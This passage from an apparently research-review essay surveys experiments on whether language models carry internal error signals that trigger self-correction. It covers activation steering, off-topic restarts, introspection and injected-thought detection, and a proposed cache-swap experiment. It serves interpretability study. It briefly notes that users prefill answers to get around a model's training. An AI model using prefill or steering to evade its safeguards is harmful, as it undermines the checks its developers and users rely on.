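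Final accuracy can be a poor measure of whether an error signal triggers review at the right times. Yuan and colleagues retried all the wrong answers and no others, as a perfect trigger would, and accuracy rose by only one point. An internal error signal that started a review after every mistake, and never otherwise, could have raised accuracy just as little, so a lack of improvement in such a model doesn't show whether the signal triggers review perfectly or not at all.

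Yuan and colleagues steered only by subtracting the error signal, as though it caused the wrong reasoning. If the signal instead triggers corrections, subtracting it should reduce them. Accuracy should then fall in a model that corrects itself often and stay about the same in one that rarely does. The small changes they observed are compatible with the second case. To test whether the signal triggers corrections, they would also have had to add it and count how many corrections began.

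More generally, adding a fixed vector should be able to repair errors only when they all need the same change. In Countdown, the right move after a dead end depends on the numbers and the target, so the same vector cannot specify it in every puzzle. A fixed vector could in principle encourage the model to go back, since that decision is the same in every puzzle.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical solutions in which a model wrote a minus instead of a plus but did the rest of the calculation correctly. In integration problems, subtracting one direction changed the sign in 13 of 14 such errors by Llama 3.3 70B. The same intervention turned correct minus signs into errors, so the direction carried the choice of sign rather than information about error. Similarly, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State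 and Model Output Across Training*, report that steering with a probe can repair some errors about pairings given in the prompt. Their probe identifies the correct item, so the steering can push the model toward a specific answer.

The sign experiment also shows that steering can fail even when a signal has a causal role. In the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, Agarwal and colleagues found that the layers responsible for the sign were just as late in the network, but the same intervention changed almost nothing. About 15 layers contributed to the choice, and together they favoured the written sign by a much larger margin. An error signal that many layers contribute to could resist steering in the same way.

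In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe's error detection rate fell from 96–100 per cent to 32–39 per cent when a corrupted value earlier in the reasoning was replaced, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. The paper takes this as a sign that the probed direction may not be the immediate cause of the wrong answer, and claims only that the error can be decoded. The experiment did not test whether the direction would make the model stop and check.

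### What the authors could reply

Yuan and colleagues could reply that they meant only that the signal can't be used to improve reasoning, and their results mostly support that narrower claim for the two models they steered. They could also point out that about 65 per cent of the wrong solutions combined high stated confidence with a high error score from the probe, and that the first steps contained almost no hedging. If the signal regularly triggered corrections, one would expect more signs of doubt.

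This is reasonable evidence that the signal seldom leads to correction in these models. It is weaker than it appears, because solutions that the model corrects no longer count as wrong and so drop out of the comparison. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B also had no special training to reconsider. They might have the signal without having learned to respond to it, much as Ward and colleagues found a direction in base Llama that caused backtracking only in the distilled model. Yuan and colleagues probed a distilled R1 model, with an AUROC of 0.852 on new problems, but they do not report steering or patching it.

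Accuracy is a fairer measure of whether a signal triggers correction in Nwadike and colleagues' model, which had learned to backtrack, than in a model that almost never repairs its answers. If steering had made their model go back at dead ends, it should have solved more puzzles, but it did not do so consistently under any of the settings.

However, they applied the same push whether or not the search had reached a dead end, so the effects of helpful and harmful backtracking could cancel out, much as helpful and harmful revisions rose and fell together in Hu's experiment. An intervention that acts only when something seems wrong would more closely imitate a natural error signal.

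In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) monitored up to three attention heads for outputs that moved unusually far along directions separating wrong solutions from right ones, and removed that part of the output. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.8 to 53.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 61.4 to 64.8 per cent in a Gemma 4 model. The Llama result is the best of several settings tried on the same benchmark, the weakest of which gave 49.2 per cent, and the margins of error for Gemma overlap. The main comparisons also did not include a random set of directions, so some of the gain could come from disturbing the heads at those moments. The results are still some evidence that intervening on error-related directions can improve reasoning, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether the model reconsidered a step or simply made fewer mistakes.

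## Models pushed off topic that interrupt themselves

Processing the same text again normally recreates the same hidden states, so it is hard to tell whether a model corrects itself because of an internal signal or because of what it has written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied errors whose cause is not in the text. While models answered a question, they steered them towards an unrelated topic by altering their hidden states. In some answers, the model broke off with words such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. It might have reacted to the change in its hidden states or to the off-topic words it had written. An experimenter can help separate these explanations by supplying the same words without the steering.

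### Steering an answer off topic

In one example, a user asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while the researchers steered it towards lists of human body positions. The model wrote that the method depends on the position of the body. It told the user to stand with their feet together, lean forward and count how often they felt a "zap". After also describing a sitting position, it wrote that these methods were not real, apologised, and explained how to count possible outcomes, even though the steering stayed on throughout.

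The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many features, each with its own direction. The researchers added one feature's direction at layer 33 of 80, at every token the model generated. For each of 38 how-to questions, they excluded the 100 features most active in ordinary answers, so that the added topic would be unrelated to the question. They set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that scored about 30 out of 100, because weak steering hardly changes an answer and strong steering produces nonsense.

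Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the answers and counted a new attempt only when the steered model explicitly started over. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its steered answers. It then scored higher in about half of those cases, or 3.8 per cent of all steered answers. Four smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families restarted in at most 1.1 per cent of answers.

Without steering, none of the five models restarted in 7,892 answers, so the questions alone did not prompt restarts. But the unsteered answers also contained no off-topic text, so this comparison cannot show whether the steered models restarted because of the internal disturbance or because of the off-topic words they had written. Steering with directions computed from random Wikipedia article titles gave nearly the same rate of improved answers (3.6 per cent of 278), so the effect probably does not depend on the autoencoder.

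### Removing 26 features

To find features involved in the restarts, the researchers compared answers paired with the right question to the same answers paired with a different one. They picked 26 features whose activity differed and removed them from the hidden states while steering Llama as before. As a control, they removed random sets of 26 features that were about as active.

| Features removed | Restarted | Restarted and improved | Average score of first attempt |
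|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% | 26.3 |
| The 26 selected features | 5.5% | 2.8% | 27.4 |
| Random features | 7.9% | 4.2% | 27.1 |

Removing the selected features cut restarts by a quarter, and removing random ones did not. The first attempts were about equally bad in every condition, so the drop in restarts was not due to the model having less to correct. About half of the remaining restarts still led to a better answer. The features therefore affect whether the model restarts much more than whether restarting improves the answer.

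It is less clear what these features represent. Only about half were clearly more active in off-topic text. The labels of several others refer to dismay at a mistake, backtracking, or an assistant that needs to correct something. Removing features like these might make it harder for the model to write a retraction, even if it still detects that it has left the topic.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried 20 new questions, on which Llama restarted in 9.6 per cent of steered answers. Removing only the 18 features that were more active in off-topic text lowered this to 5.4 per cent, and removing only the other eight lowered it to 4.6 per cent. Each rate comes from only 11 to 23 restarts, so the difference between the two subsets means little. But a feature that detects off-topic text should be among the 18, so simple detection does not easily explain why removing the other eight also reduced restarts.

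The timing of the activity is weaker evidence. In 146 successful corrections, the 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that were right from the start. Their activity began to fall before the model wrote its correction. However, this compares off-topic text with on-topic text. Connecting the activity with restarting would require a comparison with off-topic answers that the model never corrected.

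### The same text without the disturbance

In the decisive control, the researchers prefilled the model's turn with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and let an unsteered copy of Llama continue. The text alone determined every hidden state in this copy.

| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarts that improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
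| Unsteered, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions, no prefill | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

The steered rate is lower here than the 7.4 per cent in the main experiment because the researchers needed long off-topic passages as prefills, which excluded questions on which the model had corrected itself early.

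The unsteered copy restarted even though it had no disturbance to detect, so reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. The copy also restarted more often than the steered model, when it should have restarted less often if detecting the disturbance were the main trigger. Steering seems to have hindered both the trigger and the repair. The repair improved without steering because nothing was pushing the new attempt back towards body positions.

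The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers did not keep separate steered counts for each length of text. Some steered answers may also have stayed partly on topic and needed less correction, whereas every prefill began off topic. The control also does not rule out that the steered model used the disturbance itself. Models can sometimes report a concept that researchers have injected into their hidden states, and a similar ability could have contributed to some of the restarts, although the restart rates can be explained without it.

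Reading about body positions probably activates some of the same features as steering towards body positions, so an off-topic signal could be present in both the steered run and the unsteered copy. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same hidden state as steering does. The possible prompts correspond to separate points in a continuous space, and a steering vector almost always moves the state to somewhere between them. So the copy did not have the steered states, but the proof doesn't rule out a shared signal, because two different states can have much the same effect.

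Even the unsteered copy explicitly restarted in only about one in ten off-topic passages. It may have returned to the question without an explicit restart in some of the others, which the scoring would not have counted. Instructing the steered model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. As with adding "Wait" after an error, the model could often start a correction that it would not have started by itself. The instruction may have made it act on a judgement it was already making, or check more often whether it was on topic.

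Training had a similar effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned it on synthetic answers that go off topic and then recover, training it only on the text from the correction onwards. The share of answers that it restarted and improved rose from 0.4 to 18.3 per cent because it restarted more often. Each restart was no more likely to succeed than before.

### Reading also works through hidden states

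The control shows that a model can restart without the disturbance, but the restart may still depend on an internal signal, because the unsteered copy also processes the text through its hidden states. Those states may hold a stored evaluation of the passage by the end of the sentence about leaning forward, or the model may instead evaluate the passage as it begins the next sentence. The copy would restart in either case, so the experiment does not settle when the evaluation happens.

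In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B read answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its next-token predictions had lower entropy on its own text. They traced part of this effect to an internal representation of surprise, meaning how improbable the latest token was under the model's preceding prediction. Steering the hidden states towards those typical of surprising tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards those typical of unsurprising tokens lowered it. Reading text that differs from the model's predictions therefore produces an internal signal that changes what the model is likely to write next.

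Surprise might also explain why the unsteered copy restarted more often. A passage about standing positions is a very unlikely answer to a question about probability, but steering towards body positions makes the same words less surprising. This is speculative because Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy, not whether the model reconsidered anything.

In another experiment, they asked the model to report whether the experimenter had written the start of its answer. For example, the user asked it to think of a food, and the prefilled answer began with "Haggis is". On five topics, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the verdict that the answer was prefilled. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values at the positions of the user's request with those from a different request, which in this example was to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics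 and to 0.16 on the fifth. The replacement had this effect even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it.

The model therefore stored information about its intended answer as it read the user's request, but compared the actual answer with that information only when it had to report. The part of the change along the representations of surprise and entropy did not affect the verdict, so the model has at least two ways of registering that a text is not what it would have written. The steered Llama might have made a similar comparison when it interrupted itself, because the steering acted on the tokens it generated and left the states at the question intact. In this experiment, however, the researchers had told the model to look for a prefill, whereas Llama's restarts were mostly unprompted.

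McKenzie and colleagues became more cautious about their result between versions. Their project page still gives an earlier title, which presents the work as evidence for "internal consistency monitoring", and describes the 26 features as circuits that drive the behaviour. In the lay summary for the published version, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, they write that the model often restarts because it reads its own off-topic text, and they do not claim that the 26 features are a clearly characterised circuit for detecting such text. They still argue that ordinary text continuation cannot fully explain why the model stays on topic after restarting.

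### Staying on topic after a restart

A model that has begun to explain probability properly will tend to continue doing so, and this alone might offset the steering. The researchers tested this on 447 answers in which Llama had restarted and improved. A steered answer with no text before it scored 8.7 on average. When they supplied on-topic text of matched length and let the steered model continue from it, the continuation scored 30.4. The text that Llama wrote after its own corrections, also under steering, scored 54.5. The on-topic start therefore accounts for

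(30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7) ≈ 0.47

or just under half of the difference.

The remainder could come from how the answers were selected, which is a more ordinary explanation than internal resistance that stays active after the restart, though that is also possible. The average of 54.5 covers only the 447 answers that improved, so it leaves out every restart that failed. The continuations from supplied text were not selected this way.

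The contexts also differed. After a correction, the model can attend to a statement that the earlier material was wrong, which on-topic text of the same length does not provide. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that the effects of text and steering on a model's behaviour add up in log-odds. Applied to this case, their account would give

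log-odds of staying on topic = starting value + evidence from the text − push from steering

Suppose the log-odds of on-topic text under steering are −2, a probability of 12 per cent. On-topic text that adds 2 raises the probability to 50 per cent, and a retraction that adds another 2 raises it to 88 per cent. A constant push can therefore lose most of its effect even if the model has no special mechanism for resisting it. Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested yes-or-no questions about personality and values in models of about 8 to 9 billion parameters. We don't know whether the effects add in the same way for topics in a 70-billion-parameter model.

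A penalty the researchers used to prevent repetitive output may also have contributed. It lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, so a long passage about standing and sitting would make those words less likely in the next attempt. A start that never mentioned them would not have this effect. A fairer comparison would have the steered model continue many times from each retraction, with the off-topic passage still in place, and score every continuation whether or not it improved.

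## Introspection experiments, and what an error signal is about

When researchers steer a model off topic, they alter both its hidden states and the text it writes, and either could make it interrupt itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025 by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, describes an experiment that kept the text the same. Lindsey changed only the hidden states before a word in the model's turn, and the model became more likely to accept that word as its own. He designed the experiment to test introspection, meaning a model's ability to report on its own internal states. It is also one of the few tests of whether a model uses its earlier hidden states when it judges its own output.

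### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind as they read it. He prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that or if it was an accident. Models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

To find out what this verdict depends on, Lindsey computed a vector for each word. For "bread", he took the model's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of its hidden states before it answered the same request about other words. The difference should capture what is distinctive about the model's state when it is about to talk about bread. He then added the vector to the hidden states at the tokens of the sentence, which come before the prefilled answer. With the vector added, the model called "bread" an accident less often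 and sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

Lindsey tested 50 pairs of a sentence and a word, and had another Claude model judge the replies. As controls, he injected either nothing or the vector for an unrelated word. Of the nine released models he tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effect beyond these controls, and many of the others showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly past the middle layer. Injecting the vector after the prefilled word, into the tokens of the user's question, had no similar effect.

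This is close to the test needed for a stored evaluation. The conversation, including the user's question, has the same words with and without the injection, so the text can't explain why the verdict changes. The verdict depends on hidden states from before the word.

However, the injected vector only gives the model what it was about to say, to compare with the word, and is not itself a judgement of the word. The model could make that comparison at "bread", where its state can also reflect the injection, and store the result until the user asks, or it could wait and make the comparison then. The injection would change the verdict either way. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's later experiment with "haggis", Llama seems to have made the comparison only when it had to report.

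The injection may also have changed how the model understood the sentence. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but he suggests elsewhere in the paper that copying may rely on earlier layers than reporting a "thought" does. The model could therefore copy the sentence correctly while its middle layers treated it as related to bread. "Bread" would then be a sensible answer, and the model could accept it by working out again what it would say. Lindsey allows that the model may recompute the answer from the raw text, look up a stored prediction, or do something in between.

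Comparing a word with what the model intended to write can catch slips, where the two differ, but not mistakes in the intention. If a model intends to write "Sydney" and does, the comparison finds nothing wrong, even if Sydney is the wrong answer. The comparison is useful when somebody else has supplied the word, or when random sampling has picked a word that the model considered unlikely. Lindsey points out that users often prefill answers to get around a model's training, which may be why the newer models developed this check. Most of the natural errors in the experiments on retraction and verification were answers that the model favoured, so this comparison would miss them.

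### Detecting an injected thought

In another experiment in the same paper, Lindsey told the models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they noticed one. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

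Success depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of positive answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and the internal state must cause it. The causal path must not run through text the model has already written, so a steered model that notices its strange topic by reading its own answer does not qualify. Finally, the model must represent the state as one of its own states. An impulse to say "love" would not be enough, even if it led the model to complete "I am thinking about" with that word. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

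Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that experiments like this do not establish introspection in a strong sense. They set their own two conditions. One is privileged access, which requires the report to draw on something in the model's states that the input alone does not reveal. The other is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation of another internal state. Fleming and Daw use "second-order" differently. A second impression of the same question can help a person detect an error without representing anything about the first.

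### Access that an observer lacks

Privileged access needs a careful definition in a language model, because anyone with a copy of the model can normally recompute its hidden states from the text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

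Singh and colleagues found that an apparently introspective task failed a comparison of this kind. In the original study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt contradicted a fact that the model had memorised, for example by presenting Rome as the capital of France. The researchers used the hidden states to compute how strongly the memorised fact weighed against the claim, and sorted the results into three classes. The model then had to predict the class from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 per cent. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the same classes from only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The probe was right 50 per cent of the time for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. The models may have been responding simply to how common the names are, much as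 a probe for correctness may detect that a question is obscure.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It describes work by Binder and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Singh and colleagues reply that the model could do this by simulating its answer and reading off the property it was asked about. That method gives the model privileged access but doesn't require it to represent its own states. The survey also describes a study of whether models can report their own linguistic knowledge. The models' judgements of whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

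For error signals, the best evidence of privileged access is the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions.

### Altered states and altered prompts

Lindsey's detection experiment meets the condition of privileged access, because injecting a vector gives the model information that the text does not reveal. Singh and colleagues object to what he infers from the experiment. His trials were either normal or injected, so "somebody altered my states" and "something is odd here" were true on exactly the same trials.

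To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt. Its opening passage told the model that it was obsessed with X, where X was one of 32 concepts, and that everything it wanted to say related to X. A model that can detect when its states have been altered from outside should not report an injection in these trials.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed Lindsey's original test, with many correct detections and few false alarms on normal trials. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Singh and colleagues then gave the models a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity. They also note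 that Llama did better on the original test than Claude had, so if the test measures introspection, Llama would be more introspective than Claude.

The altered prompt tells the model to connect everything to X, and the model can obey by claiming to have a thought about X. Some of Llama's reports may therefore reflect compliance rather than a feeling that something is odd. Qwen's results do not fit a stable sensitivity to irregularity very well either, since adding an option made it deny disturbances it had previously reported.

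### A year of replications

Other attempts to repeat Lindsey's detection result have produced conflicting findings. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a search across layers and injection strengths that found no case meeting his strict criterion, which included naming the concept. The post suggests an explanation based on Lederman and Mahowald's finding that large open models could detect an anomaly without identifying the concept. Singh and colleagues counted detection alone, which may be why they got a positive result in a smaller Llama model.

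Another possibility is that the injection makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated yes-or-no questions under injection and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?* looks for the same bias in open models by measuring answer scores, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. It concludes that these models do not meet its conditions for distinguishing introspection from a mere reaction to the intervention.

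By contrast, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection is robust across a variety of prompts, with moderate success and no false positives. They found that detection was strongest when the model answered as a trained assistant, and conclude that the ability comes largely from training after pretraining.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Derek Shiller reviewed this work and repeated many of the experiments on a wide range of models. He called the results "fairly messy". He examined the relation between accurate reports and a model's habit of denying that it has mental states, and tested several explanations that do not involve introspection. He thinks these other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it. He does not consider the question settled, because outsiders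 cannot examine the most promising models directly. But since ordinary explanations account for so much in open models, he argues that the companies now have to show that their own models are different.

### What defenders can still say

Defenders can agree with Shiller about access and still hold that Claude has an ability the open models lack. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude's hidden states, and Lindsey found large differences even among Claude models. The claim could therefore still be true, though nobody outside Anthropic can currently check it.

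A model may also monitor its states without knowing what disturbed them, just as a person can notice that they are thinking strangely without knowing whether a drug or a suggestion is the cause. A prompt about obsession changes the model's states too, so a report that something is unusual would be correct on those trials, and only the explanation would be wrong. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine monitor could be unaware of where its states came from, and that a model could learn to name the source without monitoring anything. Their experiment is evidence against the claim that models detect tampering in particular, but it doesn't rule out that they monitor their states in some other way.

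The prefill experiment, which they did not repeat, is harder to explain by sensitivity to irregularity. An injection makes the model's states more unusual, so a model that responded only to irregularity should have disowned "bread" more often. The tested model disowned the word less often, and the drop was larger than any caused by an unrelated vector, so the content of the injection mattered.

This does not show that the model represented its intention as an intention. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads may compare the word in the answer with the word that earlier states predicted. This would resemble the digit matching that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in arithmetic, and digit matching would not normally be called introspection.

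Training can also improve detection. Singh and colleagues mention that Qwen2.5 32B detected 95.5 per cent of injections, with no false positives, after Rivera and Africa fine-tuned it. But the training may have given the model a special mechanism for this task, so its success is weak evidence about what models do without such training.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that a language model learns to predict text written by others, so it is hard to see what it would gain from learning to introspect. This argument applies best to pretraining. A model trained further on its own answers, with rewards for correct ones, could benefit from tracking when those answers are likely to fail. It is a separate question whether such a signal would be about the model or only about its answers.

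### Three things an error signal could mean

Suppose a model has written that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and its hidden state at the full stop contains an error signal that later leads to a retraction. The signal could represent that the sentence is false, that the model itself said something wrong, or that the model's own state is unreliable, for example because it was guessing.

The same retraction could follow in each case, but the signals would differ in other situations. The table gives the level a perfectly accurate signal should have under each interpretation.

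| Situation | "This sentence is false" | "What I said is wrong" | "My state is unreliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user writes "Sydney", and the model knows better | High | Low | Low |
| The model writes "Sydney" from a firm but mistaken memory | High | High | High |
| The model guesses "Canberra" and happens to be right | Low | Low | High |

Real signals are not perfectly accurate, which makes these differences harder to detect. A model that guesses "Canberra" may also represent that answer as probably false, which would look much like a representation of its own unreliability. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could have a trusted source confirm the answer. A signal that the answer is false should then weaken, while a signal about how the model arrived at it should remain, because the model still guessed.

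The available evidence mostly favours a signal about the sentence, or about how well an answer fits its question. Kumaran and colleagues' probe for the signal in Gemma carried over well to GPT-4o's answers, which the prompt attributed to a "candidate". It should have carried over less well if the signal meant "what I said is wrong". Tsui's role direction distinguishes the model's words from the user's, but it carries little information about whether those words are wrong. A model could combine information about whose words they are and whether they are wrong into a representation of its own error, but no experiment has found a signal that does so.

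In Lindsey's prefill experiment, the model had to judge only whether it had meant to say the prefilled word, "bread." The word was not a false answer, because the prompt asked for whatever word came to mind.

Stated confidence is a better candidate for a signal about the model's own state, because in Gemma it varied even among right answers. But a model asked how sure it is of "Canberra" can answer from the evidence for Canberra, without examining its own state. Singh and colleagues describe a philosophical account on which people often answer "do I believe this?" in the same way, by asking whether it is true.

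### Harding's three criteria

A good probe is not enough to show even that a signal represents a sentence as false. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a model into an upstream part, which turns an input s into a hidden state h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into an output. Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, she says the hidden states represent a property if they meet three criteria: they carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and a state could in principle misrepresent the property for some input.

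The criterion of information is easy to meet. A state can meet it by carrying information about some other property, such as whether the model endorses the answer or how obscure the question is, because these properties are correlated with whether the answer is true.

Knowing how a model uses a signal narrows down what the signal could be about, but only for a given task. Harding tests for use by ablating the information and checking whether performance suffers. Gemma's newline state fails the simplest version of this test, perhaps only because the model had another copy of the information. For unprompted retraction, Yang and Jia showed that models use a signal the researchers had added, but not that they use one that occurs naturally.

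Harding includes misrepresentation because representations should help explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Her example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might say that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state can represent a noun as a verb.

Gemma seems to have many such failures, since it endorsed most of its wrong answers and the newline state usually indicated in advance that it would. The same measurements fit two descriptions of that state. If it represents whether the answer is right, it misrepresented those answers, which helps explain why the model left many of them uncorrected. If it represents whether the model endorses the answer, it was accurate for nearly all of them.

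Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains it with a brain state that occurs whenever a person sees a dog. If the state also occurs when the person mistakes something else for a dog, a theory based only on causes gives no grounds for calling this an error, because the state might mean "dog or something that looks like one". An influential reply is that the state means "dog" because it evolved to detect dogs, which makes that its function. Language models did not evolve, but on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, learning can also give a state its function.

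On this account, what an error signal represents depends on how the model was trained. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for right answers. If it strengthened a signal because the signal led the model to reconsider wrong answers, then the signal's function is to indicate wrong answers, and a high signal on a right answer is a misrepresentation. In a model trained only to predict text, a similar signal may have been useful because people often follow a dubious claim with a hedge or a correction. Its function might then be to indicate what text comes next. Harding notes that when a model has gone through several stages of training, it is unclear which stage should determine the signal's function.

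Her criteria are disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds that requirement redundant for its purposes, and adds coherence and uniformity as standards for beliefs. Uniformity means that a model represents truth in the same way across subjects. Probes for correctness often transfer poorly between tasks, so many of the signals they read are unlikely to meet this standard.

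### Higher-order theories of consciousness

The content of an error signal also matters to some theories of consciousness. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if its subject also represents itself as being in that state. For example, a person might process a red light without being conscious of seeing it, and become conscious of it when they represent themselves as seeing red.

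A signal that means "it is false that Sydney is the capital of Australia" cannot play this role because it is about Australia, or about a sentence. A model could apply the same signal to a sentence someone else wrote. The signal is a hidden state that later layers compute with, but being inside the model doesn't make it about the model. As Singh and colleagues point out, every layer of a transformer takes earlier states as its input, and a state can vary with another state without being about it.

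An error signal that means "what I said is wrong" is about the model, but speech is not a mental state. A person can learn from a recording that they said something false without attending to anything in their mind. A signal that meant "I believed something false" would come closer to what higher-order theories require. One that meant "my state is unreliable" would be about the right kind of thing, the model's own processing.

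In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derive indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. One indicator, from higher-order theories, is monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. This is close to a signal of unreliability, but it concerns perception, whereas the experiments on self-correction concern facts and calculations. In their view, each indicator makes consciousness more likely according to a theory that may be wrong, and none is sufficient on its own.

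Accurate reports alone would not show that a signal has this content. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size. The rule could be highly reliable without representing the state as a state. They suggest three other kinds of evidence: the signal should respond to different kinds of abnormal processing, the model should use it to hedge or to control what it does, and it should follow the abnormality itself rather than a cue such as the size of the state. There is some evidence that the confidence signals in Gemma meet the second criterion, since steering confidence changed how often the model abstained, but nobody has shown that they meet the other two.

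A retraction such as "Actually, that was wrong" does not report an internal state, so it fails even the fairly undemanding definition of introspection that Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* Under their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the report. "I was guessing" could qualify, but "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" could not, however the model arrived at it, because it describes only the world.

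Comșa and Shanahan do not take introspection, as they define it, to imply conscious experience, and Lindsey cautions against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his results. Self-correction also does not imply that a model represents its own mind, since the stored error signal that causes the correction could be entirely about the world.

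## An experiment that would separate stored from fresh evaluation

When a model retracts its answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a stored evaluation would act through the hidden state at the full stop ending that answer, and a fresh evaluation would act through the word "Sydney". The state and the word normally come from the same answer, but an experimenter can separate their effects by keeping the text and replacing the state at the full stop with one from a different answer.

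### Crossing the answer with the stored state

The experiment independently varies whether the visible answer is right ("Canberra") or wrong ("Sydney"), and whether the state at the full stop comes from another run with a right or wrong answer. This donor run should be about a different question, such as the capital of Canada, with "Ottawa" or "Toronto" as the answer. Otherwise the swapped state might carry the name "Canberra" along with the judgement.

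The experimenter lets the model process the text up to the full stop, then replaces the keys and values cached there in every layer with those from the other text. Replacing them in every layer makes the change last, unlike the single-layer replacements that Kumaran and colleagues made. The next token should be a fixed one, such as a newline, because the model predicts it from the full stop's own final state, which the swap doesn't change. The full stop must be at the same position in both texts because cached keys depend on position.

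A state from a wrong answer may encode a favourable judgement of that answer, as it usually did in Gemma. The donor answers and the visible answers should therefore be limited to those the model judges correctly when asked separately, meaning right answers it endorses and wrong answers it rejects. A swap cannot show that a model uses a judgement it never made, so the results would apply only to errors the model can recognise.

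Two controls measure the disruption that swapping states causes by itself. One copies a run's own state back into it, which should change nothing. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) confirmed this in a study of how models choose numbers. The other control swaps states between two right answers, or between two wrong ones.

### Measuring the verdict, the start and the success

The experimenter should measure each of three outcomes in a separate continuation of the same edited run, so that a written verdict cannot influence the revision.

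To measure the verdict, the experimenter asks the model whether the answer is right and records its scores for "yes" and "no" as well as its reply. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and it accepted every one. Yet the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores, though it always favoured "yes", separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. In such a model, a swap could shift the judgement considerably without changing any of the replies.

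To measure how often the model starts a revision, the experimenter lets it continue without any request and counts how often it says that the answer is wrong. The experimenter then measures the share of those revisions that end with the right answer. Final accuracy alone would not separate these two outcomes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that the models openly corrected the error in 27 per cent of continuations and reached the right answer in some others without doing so.

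### The pattern each explanation predicts

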